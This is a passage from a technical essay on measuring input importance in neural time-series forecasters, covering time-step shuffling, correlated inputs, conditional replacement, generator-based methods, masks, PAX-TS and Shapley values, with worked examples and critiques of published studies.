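Part of the disagreement comes from the data. The average, maximum and minimum temperatures in zone 1 all differ from those in zone 2 by 1.95 degrees. Between other zones the gap is different, but it is again the same for all three measures. The four temperature inputs therefore appear to be one series shifted by constants, and the four precipitation inputs appear to be one series multiplied by constants. Saadatfar and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, which would make the four copies of each series identical.

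If the four temperature inputs are identical, the gate weights ranked the same information first, sixth, eighth and thirteenth. The network can divide its weight among identical inputs in any way without changing its forecasts, so these ranks are largely due to chance in training. The low permutation scores for temperature are no more reliable, because each test permuted one copy and left the other three intact. Permuting all four copies together would show whether the model relies on temperature.

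It is also unclear what the permutation column measures. Saadatfar and colleagues describe removing each feature in turn and recording the loss of accuracy, but they don't mention shuffling or say what replaced the feature. They then combine the three rankings into an overall one, in which the temperature of zone 3 comes fourth. I would trust the runoff measures' lead in two of the rankings more than any position in the overall one.

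### Shuffling the order of the time steps

Shuffling within the window became a popular test in a dispute about *Transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A Transformer compares all the elements of its input with each other. This comparison ignores their order, so designers add information about position separately. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected that Transformer forecasting models still lose much of the order. They compared three of these models, FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer, with a linear model.

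On daily exchange rates, shuffling the time steps raised the linear model's mean squared error by 27 percent on average. The errors of FEDformer and Autoformer hardly changed, and Informer's rose by 2 percent. The second data set, ETTh1, contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer (the electrical device). There the increases were 81 percent for the linear model, 73 percent for FEDformer and 57 percent for Autoformer, and Informer's error did not rise. (The published averages for Informer have the two data sets the wrong way round.)

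Zeng and colleagues concluded that existing Transformers do not preserve order well. The exchange-rate results support this, because accuracy was poor there too. At a horizon of 96 days, repeating the last exchange rate gave an error of 0.081, against 0.161 for FEDformer, so the most useful fact about the window was which value came last. Even with shuffled inputs, the linear model's error was only 0.133. On ETTh1, however, the conclusion fits Informer much better than the other two Transformers, which lost nearly as much accuracy as the linear model when the inputs were shuffled.

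They also swapped the two halves of each window, which raised the errors on ETTh1 by 5 percent or less. Their standard windows are 96 and 336 hours long, so each half lasts a whole number of days and every reading keeps its time of day after the swap. The small increase therefore doesn't mean that order hardly matters on ETTh1.

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, repeated the test on three forecasters built around a pretrained language model and compared each with simpler versions, such as one trained without the language model. Shuffling all the time steps raised the errors as follows.

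| Forecaster | ETTh1, with language model | ETTh1, without | Flu cases, with language model | Flu cases, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 52% | 56% | 99% | 77% |
| OneFitsAll | 62% | 59% | 86% | 69% |
| CALF | 51% | 56% | 113% | 118% |

All of these models depended heavily on order. Tan and colleagues found that shuffling hurt the versions with a language model no more than it hurt the simpler ones, and inferred that language models have no special ability to represent order in time series. Their introduction describes this as "no appreciable change in performance", which is easy to misread. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) misreads it and states that shuffling the input "barely changes predictions".

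The narrower finding doesn't hold on the flu data, where Time-LLM lost more accuracy than all three of its simpler versions under every kind of shuffle. Even where the losses are similar, they don't show that the language model ignores order, because Time-LLM's last layer has separate weights for each position. The forecasts would therefore depend on order whatever the language model did.

Later studies have had mixed results. *From Images to Signals* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turned time series into images and used a pretrained image model to forecast the series. Shuffling the whole input window raised the model's error by 84 percent on ETTh1 and 163 percent on the flu data, compared with 76 and 116 percent for a version with a linear layer in place of the image model. Judging by the reported average errors, the two versions were about equally bad after shuffling, so the image model's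 advantage on intact windows seems to have come from using the order of the values. However, shuffling only the first half of the window on the flu data hurt the image model less than the linear version.

A more accurate model can depend less on the order of its inputs. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) tested models that classify recordings made before birth, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shuffling lowered the score of a language model that read the recordings as text from 0.849 to 0.813, and that of a specialised network from 0.824 to 0.675. The language model may have depended less on order because it used features such as the range of the values, which shuffling does not change.

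A network trained on shuffled inputs might learn to do without the order, and the type of shuffle matters here too. *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) retrained models that decode speech from seven successive brain scans. In one test all samples had the same shuffled order, and in the other each sample had its own. A fixed order destroys no information, since a linear model could learn the same weights in their new positions. One of the models nevertheless lost 4.26 points, which suggests that its design works better when adjacent inputs are scans taken one after another.

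### Removing the language model

Tan and colleagues based their main argument on removing the language model and retraining. On 13 data sets with two error measures each, at least one of three simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. But if a model and its three simpler versions were equally good, at least one of the simpler versions would beat the original about three-quarters of the time, or 19 or 20 times out of 26. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference, and only the Time-LLM and CALF results suggest that it did harm.

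*From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) objected that training and testing on the same small data sets cannot settle whether language models help, and recommended tests with little or no training data from the target series. In such a test, *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trained forecasters with and without the language model GPT-2 on 55 data sets together, then tested them on ten of those sets and seven new ones. With GPT-2's weights kept fixed, including the model lowered the error on six of the ten familiar sets and six of the seven new ones. On NASDAQ share data, one of the new sets, the mean squared error was 0.74 with GPT-2 and 1.85 without it.

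The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Qiu and colleagues also found that this version did slightly better on ETTh1 without the language model. The large gains came on unfamiliar data, which training and testing on one data set does not cover.

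## Correlated inputs and inputs that could not occur

The runoff model of the Ajichay River received what appear to be four copies of one temperature series, and removing one copy left the other three in place. Few inputs are exact duplicates, but economic and weather series often move closely together, which can make even a correctly computed score misleading. The training data may not determine how a forecaster divides its weight among such inputs. Altering one of them alone also creates combinations that the forecaster never received in training, and its output for them may be arbitrary.

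### Three forecasters that no test can tell apart

Suppose two input series $a$ and $b$ are equal in every window of the data. The forecasters $2a$, $a+b$ and $3a-b$ then give identical forecasts. If we replace $a$ with an independent series $a'$ that has the same mean and the same variance $v$, the forecast changes by $c\,(a'-a)$, where $c$ is the forecaster's weight on $a$. This change has variance $2c^2v$, because the difference between two independent series of variance $v$ has variance $2v$.

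| Response variance | $2a$ | $a+b$ | $3a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace $a$ alone | 8v | 2v | 18v |
| Replace $b$ alone | 0 | 2v | 2v |

The score for $a$ differs by a factor of nine between equally accurate forecasters. More data from the same source would not help to choose between them, because their forecasts agree on every window in which $a=b$. Their losses are therefore identical in training and testing, whatever the loss function. The forecaster $c\,a + (2-c)\,b$ fits equally well for any $c$, so the score for $a$ can take any value from zero upwards.

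The training procedure therefore determines $c$. A penalty on squared weights favours $a+b$, while the Lasso's penalty on absolute weights is the same for $2a$ and $a+b$. Without a penalty, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step because the inputs are equal. The difference between the weights stays at its random starting value, which determines which input looks more important.

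The ambiguity fades slowly as the inputs become less correlated. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.99, the forecasts $2a$ and $a+b$ differ by $a-b$, which has a variance of only $0.02v$. If the outcome also contains noise of variance $v$, a linear regression on 100 independent windows would estimate the weight on $a-b$ with a standard error of about 0.7. The correct weight is 1 for $2a$ and 0 for $a+b$, so the data would provide little evidence for one forecaster over the other.

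An economic forecaster may receive hundreds of series that move together. In *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, Goulet Coulombe (2022) argues that analysing the partial derivatives of 200 such series "borders on the meaningless", even in a linear regression. A partial derivative describes what happens when one series moves and the other 199 stay fixed, which may never happen in the data. In the example above, the derivatives with respect to $a$ are 2, 1 and 3. Goulet Coulombe adds that deep networks tend to use every input a little, so importance scores for single series are rather inconclusive.

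His remedy is to build groups into the network, which forecasts US inflation from a database of 248 series. The inputs enter through separate branches, or "hemispheres", for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, real activity and commodity prices. The basic version adds the branches' outputs to produce the forecast, so an economist can see how much of it comes from real activity without having to divide that contribution among dozens of employment and production series. But the branches then cannot interact, so a tight labour market cannot amplify the effect of an oil price rise. The same ambiguity can also arise between branches. If real activity and expectations moved together throughout the record, the data would not determine how to divide the forecast between them.

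### Combinations absent from training

Nonlinear forecasters are even less constrained. Adding $10(a-b)^2$ to the forecaster $a+b$ changes nothing when the inputs are equal, so no test on real windows would detect it. At $a=b=1$ the forecast is still 2, but raising $a$ to 3 gives 44 instead of 4. A trained network is unlikely to contain exactly this term, but training does not rule out odd behaviour where there are no data.

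Running a model on inputs unlike any in its training data is called *extrapolation*. A random walk that strays outside the training range causes extrapolation because its values are extreme. Correlated inputs can also cause it, since their combination may be new even when each value is ordinary.

Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; expanded with Zhou and published in 2021) that shuffling one input at a time produces many combinations that could not occur. If a model receives both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In a river forecaster, shuffling temperature alone would pair July heat with January snow cover. The resulting score depends heavily on how the model extrapolates to these combinations.

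To test this, they generated data from a known formula with ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

They fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression to 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times. With independent inputs, shuffling ranked the inputs correctly in all three models. When they gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9, shuffling the inputs of the forest and the network ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same weight, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. In a variant with weights of 0.8 on $x_1$ and $x_2$, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

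The linear regression kept the right order throughout. It extrapolated too, but the true relation is linear everywhere, so its extrapolations were correct.

Hooker and Mentch examined the other two models in a smaller experiment, training 100 forests and 100 networks on 200 cases each. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise; $x_2$ did not affect it but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Away from the data, the forests' predictions varied with $x_2$. A decision tree can only return the average outcome of a group of training cases, and for a point in an empty corner those cases may come from either end of the data. The networks' predictions scattered much more widely away from the data than within it. Because of this scatter, retraining from several initial weights is a useful check for extrapolation, as with the LSTM of GDP shocks.

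It is less clear how much this affects neural networks in practice. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-input simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The forest's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose with the correlation, as before, but the network's scores stayed close to their values for independent inputs. The network explained about 99 percent of the variance in new cases, so it had probably learned something close to the linear formula.

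Their most striking failure came from a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs and was fitted to Boston house values. For one house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the model predicted 6.0. Explaining that prediction required running the model on altered versions of the house, and for one of these it predicted about −1,000.

### Replacement that respects the other inputs

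Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model without the input, as described in the last section, or *conditional replacement*, which draws new values that are plausible given the other inputs. For a window with deep snow, the new temperature would be a winter one. In their simulation, conditional replacement and three kinds of retraining produced the same ranking, and the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell as the correlation rose.

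For a linear regression with weight $\beta_j$ on input $j$, the error increase under conditional replacement is, on average,

$$\text{EI}_j = 2\,\beta_j^2\;\text{Var}(x_j \mid \text{the other inputs}),$$

where the variance covers only the part of $x_j$ that the other inputs do not predict. Ordinary shuffling gives the same formula with the full variance of $x_j$. Take two normally distributed inputs with weight 1, variance $v$ and a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling one raises the squared error by $2v$, and conditional replacement raises it by only $0.38v$.

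Borgonovo and colleagues report a similar fall in what they call the ground truth for $x_1$ and $x_2$, from 0.167 for independent inputs to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. Both figures come from the true formula, for which ordinary shuffling would give about 0.167 at any correlation. The fall occurs because conditional replacement measures something different from shuffling, not because it corrects for extrapolation, since the true formula is right everywhere. *Towards Daily High-resolution Inundation Observations using Deep Learning and EO* (2022), a study of flood mapping, says that permutation measures a model's overall reliance on an input, while conditional importance measures the input's unique contribution.

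Fisher and colleagues suggested a simple way to carry it out, which Borgonovo and colleagues refine:

1. Convert every input to a normal scale by its rank, so that the median becomes 0 and extreme values fall in the tails.
2. Predict the chosen input from the other inputs with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals (the part that the regression misses) between cases, and add them back to the predictions.
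4. Convert the result to the original scale and run the model on it.

The conversion keeps every new value within the recorded range. If the inputs are jointly normal once they are on the normal scale, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. In the Boston regression, the error increase for one input, the share of land zoned for large lots, fell from about 220 to 0.72. The first figure was already suspect because the variance of the house values is only 84.

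Conditional replacement can also hide heavy reliance. In the example with $a=b$, knowing $b$ fixes $a$ exactly, so the replacement value equals the original and all three forecasters have a response of zero. These equally good forecasters get equal scores, even though the forecaster $2a$ depends entirely on $a$. Even at a correlation of 0.99, its response variance is only about $0.16v$, compared with $8v$ for unrestricted replacement. If the agency that publishes $a$ changed the definition of $a$ next month, this forecaster would go wrong at once, and its users would have had little warning from the conditional score.

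Low scores for several inputs do not mean that the analyst can drop them all. If a linear model has two inputs with weight 1, variance $v$ and a correlation of 0.9, retraining it without one of them raises the squared error by $0.19v$, while retraining it without both raises the error by $3.8v$. Hooker and Mentch point out that no set of single-input scores reveals this joint effect. In their random forest for predicting hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, which suggests that other inputs could replace it.

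### Generators for time series

In a time series, plausible values for an input depend on the past as well as on the other inputs. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a *generator*, to produce them. FIT and WinIT use generators to explain models that update a prediction at every time step, such as the risk that a patient in intensive care will die within 48 hours.

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time. They observed that plain perturbation of series with a trend produces unlikely values. Their procedure is:

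1. Train a recurrent generator that gives a joint distribution for all series at time $t$ based on their past.
2. Run the model on the data up to $t-1$ and again on the data up to $t$, to see how its prediction changes.
3. Keep the new value of the chosen series $S$, and draw the new values of all the other series from the generator, conditional on the past and on the value of $S$.
4. Run the model on many such draws and average the predictions.

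The score is

$$I(S,t) = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{S,t}),$$

where $p_t$ is the full prediction, $p_{t-1}$ the previous one and $p_{S,t}$ the average from step 4. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. If the new value of $S$ explains the whole change in the prediction, the last term is zero and the score is at its highest.

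FIT keeps the chosen series and replaces the rest, which is the reverse of the usual test. When inputs are redundant, it can therefore credit a series the model never uses. Suppose the model outputs $2a$, and $a$ and $b$ are always equal. If FIT keeps only $b$, a perfect generator fills in $a$ exactly, so $b$ gets full credit.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, developed WinIT to capture delayed effects. It does remove the chosen series:

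1. Train a generator to continue the series for several steps from past data.
2. For a prediction at time $t$, replace the values of the series from time $s$ to $t$ with draws from the generator, and keep the other series as they were.
3. Average the model's predictions over the draws and measure how far they lie from the original prediction.
4. Repeat with the values from $s+1$ to $t$ replaced, and subtract. The difference is the score of the value at time $s$.

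WinIT needs the subtraction because later values of a series carry much of the same information as the value at $s$. It then averages the scores over the predictions at time $s$ and the steps that follow.

The WinIT generator receives only data from before time $s$, although a plausible replacement should also fit the other series between $s$ and $t$. For example, a patient's generated blood pressure may continue smoothly from the previous hour but be inconsistent with the heart rate recorded in the same hour. WinIT therefore reduces implausible jumps in time but can still create combinations of values across series that would not occur.

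In one artificial test, a spike in the first of three series switched the correct label. When the label switched immediately, FIT scored 0.80 at locating the spike, where 1 is perfect. When the label switched two steps later, FIT scored 0.002, because it measures a value's importance only by the change in prediction at the same step. WinIT scored above 0.99 in both cases. The three series were independent, so the test does not measure how either method handles correlated inputs. Both papers tested only classifiers, and a generator for a long forecasting window would have much more to learn.

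Any conditional method depends on this second model, the generator. If the generator misses a link between two series, the replacements no longer resemble the data. If its distribution is too narrow, the replacements stay too close to the real values and the scores are too low.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether conditional replacement is the right goal. Much of the dispute concerns *Shapley values*, which divide among the inputs the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. To compute them, the analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes, and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. At each stage, the analyst can draw values for the unrevealed inputs from their distribution given the revealed inputs, or from their usual joint distribution, whatever the revealed inputs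 are.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for ignoring the revealed inputs when choosing replacement values for the others. Their example is the model $f = x_1$, with two inputs that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. When both are 1, the prediction exceeds the average by 0.5. Unconditional replacement assigns all of this to $x_1$. Conditional replacement assigns 0.25 to each input, although the model does not use $x_2$.

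Their argument is about causes within the computer program, not in the outside world. The numbers that enter a program cause its output, however the real quantities behind them are related. To learn the effect of one number, an analyst should set it without affecting the others, as in any experiment. On this view, combinations that never occur in the world are not a flaw, since the program still returns an output for them.

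They also tested both versions on linear models, where unconditional replacement came closer to the correct answer. This result adds little to the argument because they defined the correct answer as the weight times the input's distance from its mean, which is what unconditional Shapley values give for a linear model.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland instead argued for conditional replacement in risk management, because unconditional replacement evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in practice and so gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs. This might worry a bank or an insurer because, as in the Boston house example, an explanation built on a prediction of −1,000 describes the model accurately but has little to do with how it behaves in use.

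Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. In the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value, then set the top ten to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the unconditional ranking. An applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs to know which inputs the bank's model uses, because changing a correlated input that the model ignores has no effect.

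In the second example, the model was only a means of learning about biology. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the group, and ranking the genes by them recovered more of the 40 true causes.

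The second example is weaker support for conditional explanations than it seems, because Chen and colleagues got similar results with unconditional Shapley values after replacing the Lasso with an *elastic net*, a linear regression whose penalty spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours. Researchers who want to learn about the world may therefore find it easier to fit a different model than to compute conditional explanations.

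A variable can have a nonzero conditional score even when it is not an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, yet the index still had some importance under conditional Shapley values because it was correlated with the inputs. Conditional scores can therefore help detect a model that relies indirectly on a characteristic its designers meant to exclude. However, a conditional Shapley value above zero does not prove that a forecaster's output responds to a series.

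Conditional methods can also differ in how much credit they give the same input. For the model $2a$ with $a=b$, conditional replacement of one input gives $b$ no credit, conditional Shapley values give it half, and FIT with a perfect generator gives it full credit. An analyst who reports a conditional score needs to say whether the method removed the input, kept only that input, or averaged over different orders of adding inputs.

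*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both conditional and unconditional methods. Conditional methods require a further model of how the inputs are related, while unconditional methods rely on unrealistic inputs. Some later methods are meant to combine the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one that keeps the unconditional calculation but uses only input combinations close to the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits a score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between inputs.

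For a forecaster, choosing between unconditional and conditional replacement is like choosing between testing a fixed network and retraining it. Unconditional replacement suits questions about a failed data feed, because such a failure does produce unusual combinations of inputs. To find out what a series adds to the others, conditional replacement is the better fit.

### Moving correlated inputs together

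An analyst can avoid part of the dispute by perturbing correlated inputs as a group. In the example with $a=b$, the analyst would replace both series with the same new series $a'$. All three forecasts then change by $2(a'-a)$, which has variance $8v$, so the group's score does not depend on how training divided the weight. The new inputs are also still equal, as they always were in the data.

A perturbation has to keep the inputs in a group varying together. If the analyst replaces $a$ and $b$ with two unrelated series, the response variances are $8v$, $6v$ and $14v$, and the forecasters look different again. To keep the inputs together in a shuffling test, the analyst takes the windows of all series in the group from the same donor case.

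*Evaluating Deep Learning Approaches for Predictions in Unmonitored Basins* (2024) measured permutation importance in LSTMs that predict stream temperature. It shuffled related inputs together so that the models could not get a shuffled input's information from an intact one. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) instead formed its groups from the data. It clustered the inputs of a network that assigns weights to several forecasting methods, then shuffled one cluster at a time.

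Simulations give the idea limited support. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) simulated an outcome that depended on one of two inputs and varied the correlation between them. The importance of the pair stayed constant, and at perfect correlation each input individually received half of it.

Comparing different groups is harder. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) found that a group's relative importance fell as the correlation within it weakened. The random forests in that study tended to split first on inputs from a highly correlated group, even those with no influence on the outcome. Some of the effect would also appear in a linear forecaster. For two inputs with weight 1, variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, moving both together gives a response variance of $4v(1+\rho)$. This is $8v$ for identical inputs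 and $4v$ for unrelated ones, whose movements partly cancel.

A group score also does not show which series in the group matters, and grouping only helps if the groups are fairly independent. Wages, employment and output all fall in a recession, so shuffling the labour-market series as a block still pairs employment from a slump with output from a boom. Putting all these series in one group would avoid this, but the score would then show only that the forecaster uses the state of the economy.

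## Which past values matter, and for which forecast horizon

A score for a whole series, or for a group of series, does not show when the input matters. An electricity forecaster might use the last hour's temperature to predict the next hour and yesterday's temperatures to predict tomorrow. Replacing the whole temperature series disturbs both uses, so the score combines their effects. Averaging over horizons can also hide an effect. If a perturbation moves the first of 24 hourly temperature forecasts by 2.4 degrees and leaves the others unchanged, the average response is 0.1 degrees.

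To find which past values affect which horizon, the analyst has to perturb part of the input window and record the change in the forecast at each horizon separately. For tiny changes, this effect is given by the derivative of the forecast at each horizon with respect to each past value. Larger changes raise the problem of correlated inputs again, because neighbouring values of a series resemble each other and altering only one creates an implausible spike.

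### Searching for the important stretch

One solution is to shuffle a stretch of the series at a time. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, introduced a method of this kind called TIME. For each input series it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the whole series between cases and record the error increase.
2. Shuffle only the oldest half. If the error increase is a negligible share of the total, extend the stretch, and otherwise shorten it. Continue until it is the longest early stretch that hardly matters.
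3. Do the same from the recent end. The important stretch is what remains in between.
4. Shuffle the time steps within that stretch to see whether their order matters.

TIME also tests whether an error increase could be due to chance. It makes $n$ random shuffles, counts the number $k$ of shuffles whose loss is no higher than that of the real data, and computes the p-value $(k+1)/(n+1)$. Because it runs many such tests, it applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10 percent.

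In simulations with ten series, five of them relevant, TIME identified 93 percent of the relevant series, and 4 percent of the series it reported were irrelevant. The figures were 71 and 29 percent for LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's output around each case. The comparison favours TIME because the irrelevant series slightly changed the output of Sood and Craven's artificial models without making it more accurate. LIME measures changes in output, so it correctly detected some of these series, but the scoring counted them as mistakes.

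Sood and Craven then applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts deaths in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. TIME selected 31 of the 76 inputs, nearly always with an important stretch near the end of the 48 hours. An LSTM retrained on those stretches alone scored 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for LSTMs retrained on randomly chosen stretches. Guessing would score 0.5. The selected stretches therefore contain nearly all the information an LSTM needs for this task, although the original may still have responded to the rest of the data.

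TIME assumes that the important values in each series form a single unbroken stretch. If a forecaster uses the values from 24 and 48 hours ago, TIME will report a stretch that includes both and every hour in between. Its p-values also assume that cases are interchangeable. This is reasonable for separate patients, but a forecaster's overlapping windows are not interchangeable, so the p-values will tend to be too small.

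### Fitting a mask

Another approach fits a *mask* to a single prediction. The mask gives each value in the window a number $m$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means keep the value and 0 means replace it. In Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) presented in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, the replacement can be a moving average $\bar x$ of the same series, so that the network receives

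$$\tilde x_{t,j} = m_{t,j}\,x_{t,j} + (1-m_{t,j})\,\bar x_{t,j}.$$

An optimiser then looks for the mask $M$ that minimises

$$\|f(\tilde x) - f(x)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_a\,\|\text{sort}(M) - r_a\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_c \sum_{t,j} |m_{t+1,j} - m_{t,j}| .$$

The first term keeps the prediction close to the original. The second pushes a share $a$ of the mask towards 1 and the rest towards 0, because $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, with a share $a$ of ones. The last term discourages jumps in the mask from one time step to the next. The mask balances accuracy in reproducing the prediction against the number of values it keeps. An analyst can also search for the smallest $a$ that keeps the change in the prediction below a chosen limit.

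Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a known formula with 50 series of 50 time steps. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how many of the relevant values it found. Dynamask scored 0.58 when few series mattered and 0.68 when few time steps mattered. Four other methods scored between 0.14 and 0.16.

A moving average preserves the level of a series, as does a random walk that starts at the last real value. If the series is flat throughout the window, the mask can be zero everywhere, even if the forecast depends entirely on that level.

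Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, raised a different objection. If a series has regular spikes, smoothing one of them away creates an unusual input and may make an uninformative spike look important. Enguehard therefore trained a second network, $g$, to produce the replacement values along with the mask, minimising

$$\lambda_1 \|M\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|g(x)\|_1 + L\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big),$$

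where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. Without the middle term, $g$ could copy the input and the mask would be zero everywhere.

The term does not fully prevent this. Suppose a forecaster returns its only input, 0.9, and both $\lambda$s are 1, as in Enguehard's experiments. Keeping the real value gives a total loss of 1. A mask of 0 with a replacement of 0.4 gives only $0.4 + 0.5^2 = 0.65$ under squared loss, so the mask marks the only input as irrelevant.

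On artificial data where the relevant values are known, Enguehard's method had a precision (the share of selected values that are relevant) of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for Dynamask. But Crabbé and van der Schaar had reported 0.88 for Dynamask on nearly the same test, so the improvement may come more from the setup than from the learned replacements.

### Small local changes

Both mask methods add up the change over all of a model's outputs, so a forecaster's mask would not separate the horizons. PAX-TS, which Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) introduced in *PAX-TS*, is a method designed for forecasting. It raises or lowers the series around one time step $t$ and measures how a chosen property of the forecast changes. The perturbed series is

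$$x'_i = x_i\,(1 + \alpha\,w_i), \qquad w_i = \exp\!\Big[-s\Big(\frac{i-t}{d}\Big)^2\Big]\cdot\frac{\min(x_i,x_t)}{\max(x_i,x_t)},$$

for time steps up to $d$ away from $t$, and the rest of the series stays the same. The second factor reduces the change to neighbours whose values are very different from $x_t$. With Kreuzer and colleagues' settings of $d=2$ and $s=1$, a rise of 10 percent in a series that is flat at 100 gives the values 103.7, 107.8, 110, 107.8 and 103.7.

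PAX-TS then computes the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi(\hat y') - \pi(\hat y)}{\text{distance between } x' \text{ and } x},$$

where $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the forecasts before and after the change. The property $\pi$ can be the forecast's maximum, mean or trend, or its value at one horizon. PAX-TS averages the ratio over changes of 1, 5 and 10 percent in both directions, reversing the sign for decreases. Repeating this for every time step and every horizon gives a table that shows which past values affect which forecasts.

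Kreuzer and colleagues applied the method to six trained forecasters and a naive baseline on ten data sets, including hourly electricity readings, daily sales and monthly rainfall. They used windows and forecasts of 20 steps each. They sorted the resulting tables into six patterns and compared the forecasters' average errors, scaled so that the naive forecast's error is 1.

| Pattern of responses | Cases | Average error |
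|---|---|---|
| Areas of positive and negative response | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last seasonal period | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Last time step only | 24 | 0.96 |
| Same sign nearly everywhere | 8 | 0.97 |

Diagonals mean that each forecast depends on the value one season earlier. On the rainfall data, the most accurate forecaster, MultiPatchFormer, showed diagonals 12 months apart, while the much less accurate SegRNN responded mainly to the latest month.

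Kreuzer and colleagues conclude that the patterns indicate how well a forecaster performs. The rainfall comparison supports this because both forecasters had the same data. The averages in the table are weaker evidence because they mix data sets. Diagonals can only help on seasonal data, where a naive forecast tends to be poor and any good forecaster therefore has a low relative error. None of the forecasters did much better than the naive forecast on exchange rates, flu cases or Covid cases. Relying on the last value may be the best available strategy for such data.

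When there are several input series, PAX-TS can also measure how strongly each one affects the forecasts of the others. In an iTransformer model trained on ETTh1, a data set from electricity transformers, one series affected the forecasts of two others more than those two series' own past values did. Kreuzer and colleagues call these effects cross-channel correlations, but the effects show how the network responds to its inputs and may differ from the correlations in the data.

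A smooth perturbation is more plausible than a single spike, but it can make the wrong time step look most important. Suppose a forecaster outputs the latest change, $x_{10} - x_9$, and the window is flat at 100. Changing $x_{10}$ alone gives a ratio of 1. The PAX-TS perturbation around step 10 also raises $x_9$ by almost as much, so the ratio falls to 0.17 (with ordinary Euclidean distance). The largest ratio in absolute terms, 0.26, comes from a perturbation centred on $x_8$, which the forecaster does not use. As with random walks and white noise, a smooth perturbation understates a forecaster's reliance on short-run changes.

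Like elasticities, PAX-TS will miss most thresholds because it changes values by only a few percent. It also measures only how much the forecast changes, not how much its error increases.

### Shapley values

Single-value tests also work poorly when neighbouring values carry the same information. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on multiplayer games, address this by averaging each input's contribution over the possible orders of adding the inputs. They can divide either a prediction or a reduction in error among the inputs.

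The network discussed earlier receives two copies of a series and forecasts their average. In one window, both copies are 2, the outcome is also 2, and the training mean is 0.

| Real values kept | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 2 | 0 |
| One copy, the other at its mean | 1 | 1 |
| Neither, both at their means | 0 | 4 |

Removing either copy alone raises the error by 1. These two scores add up to 2, although the copies together reduce the error by 4. To compute Shapley values, we start with neither copy and restore them one at a time. The first copy restored lowers the error by 3 and the second lowers it by 1. Each copy comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is $(3+1)/2 = 2$, and the two values add up to 4.

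With more inputs, there are more orders to average over, but the values always add up to the total reduction. An input can have a negative value if restoring it tends to make the forecast worse.

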